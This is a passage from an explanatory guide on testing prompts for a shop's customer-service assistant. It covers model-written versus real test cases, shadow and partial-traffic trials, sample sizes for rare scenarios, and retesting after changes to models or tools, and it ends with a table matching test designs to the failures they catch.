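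*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compared model-written and naturally occurring conflicts between company documents. Models recognised both kinds about equally often. But there were only 27 natural conflicts, and the equivalence test allowed differences of up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference.

*The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a live search system, found that testing with model-written queries identified the right search method but greatly exaggerated its benefit for real users. The method, HyDE, has a language model draft a hypothetical answer and searches with that. On one set of model-written queries, it found relevant articles for 32.9 percentage points more queries than ordinary search did, but on real users' queries its advantage was 14.2 points. The model-written queries also implied that over 90% of searches needed a language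 model's help, while only 27.8% of real queries did under the system's rule for deciding when to use one. Real queries averaged seven words and were often keyword phrases, while the model-written ones averaged 10 to 20 words.

Simulated customers can introduce a different error by showing false differences between groups of people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen and Zhu (2026) compared survey answers written by four models with real ones and found this error in both domains they studied. A shop that tested its assistant on simulated older and younger customers could therefore fix a problem that its real customers don't have.

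The risk is greater if the same model writes both the prompt and the tests. A model that assumes every customer has already paid will build that assumption into both the refund rule and the tests, so neither will cover a café that buys on credit. Having a different model write the tests may help, but it could make the same assumption.

The shop can measure part of this gap by drawing 200 real conversations at random and checking how many fit none of the generated scenarios. If 12 don't fit, the tests miss about 6% of traffic. When a model generates the scenarios, employees' complaints, policy documents and past disputes are better starting points than a general request for difficult customers.

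### Trials on live traffic

A shadow trial uses live messages, so nobody has to invent realistic tests. The new prompt receives copies of customers' messages, but only the old prompt's replies are sent. The shop has to disable or simulate any tool that changes records, or the shadow assistant could send real refund codes. Employees then compare the two prompts' decisions wherever they differ. The trial poses no risk to customers but, as with recorded conversations, it is a fair test only up to the first reply.

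After a successful shadow trial, the shop can use the new prompt for a small random share of customers. It should assign each customer, rather than each message, to a prompt, so that nobody gets one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon. Before the trial starts, it should decide how long the trial will last, what counts as success and which harms would end it early. If someone checks the results every day and stops as soon as they look good, chance will again affect which prompt wins.

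A small trial takes a long time to reveal problems in rare scenarios. With 1,000 conversations a day, of which 2% come from business customers, a trial on 5% of customers would include about one business conversation a day. Detecting a fall in the success rate of these conversations from 85% to 75% would take about 150 days, even with plenty of results from the old prompt for comparison. Giving half of all customers the new prompt would shorten this to 25 days, but would expose ten times as many people to any fault. The shop should therefore test business disputes separately before the trial.

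### When to test again

A result applies to one prompt with one model, set of tools and mix of customers. Marchenko and Somov tested prompts on Gemma 3 12B and found four that significantly helped the group that had started out worst. None of those gains recurred when they ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts significantly harmed the same group on at least one of the new models.

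*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* moved its four prompts from Qwen3-8B to other models. They did better than prompts that ordinary GEPA had tuned for those models in four of 12 cases, worse in seven and the same in one. The paper's own conclusion is more hopeful. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower than a hand-written one on both tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores are consistent with tests of only 36 questions, which would make each answer worth almost 3 points.

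An upgrade can also fix a weakness in one scenario and leave it in another. In *XYEval*'s tests with misleading customers, success on telecom tasks fell from 92.1% to 65.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash but only from 96.5% to 93.0% for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. On airline tasks, both versions fell to 42%. A team that repeated only the telecom test after upgrading would conclude the problem was gone.

Changes in the surrounding software can also lower performance. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers altered a simulated airline-booking system in three steps. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 58% of tasks in the original system, then on 49%, 54% and 27% after the successive changes. Testing only the first two changes would have missed the largest drop.

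Century Health runs a system for extracting facts from patient records. According to Kolbeinsson and colleagues, who work there, the company measures flip rates whenever it updates a prompt or evaluates a new model, and gives unstable prompts an extra review. The shop could reasonably rerun its graded tickets from every scenario after any change to the prompt, model, tools or policies. It should also draw a fresh sample of conversations every month, because customers may have started asking about something the old tickets don't cover.

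### Which test detects which failure

No single design covers everything, so the choice depends on which failure would cost the operator most.

| Design | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tickets from the same source | Lucky winners and case patches | Shortcuts that work throughout the source |
| Scenario holdout | Rules that don't carry over to a new scenario | Scenarios unlike any the operator has recorded |
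| Transfer matrix | Which scenarios a prompt harms, and changes in rank | Small losses, unless each scenario has hundreds of tickets |
| Harder versions | Rules that assume simple cases | Failures on new topics |
| Reworded tickets or prompts | Decisions that depend on wording | Answers that are consistently wrong |
| Changed formats | Reliance on a benchmark's layout | Shortcuts that survive the change |
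| Worst-group score | Poor results hidden by a good average | Groups that are too small or that nobody defined |
| Model-written scenarios | Failures in rare situations that a model can describe | Situations that neither the model nor the operator imagined |
| Shadow trial | Failures on current messages | Anything after the first reply |
| Trial with a share of customers | Failures over whole conversations, and customers' reactions | Rare scenarios and slow-building harm |
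| Retest after a change | Gains that depended on the old model, tools or policies | New kinds of request, if the shop reuses only old tickets |
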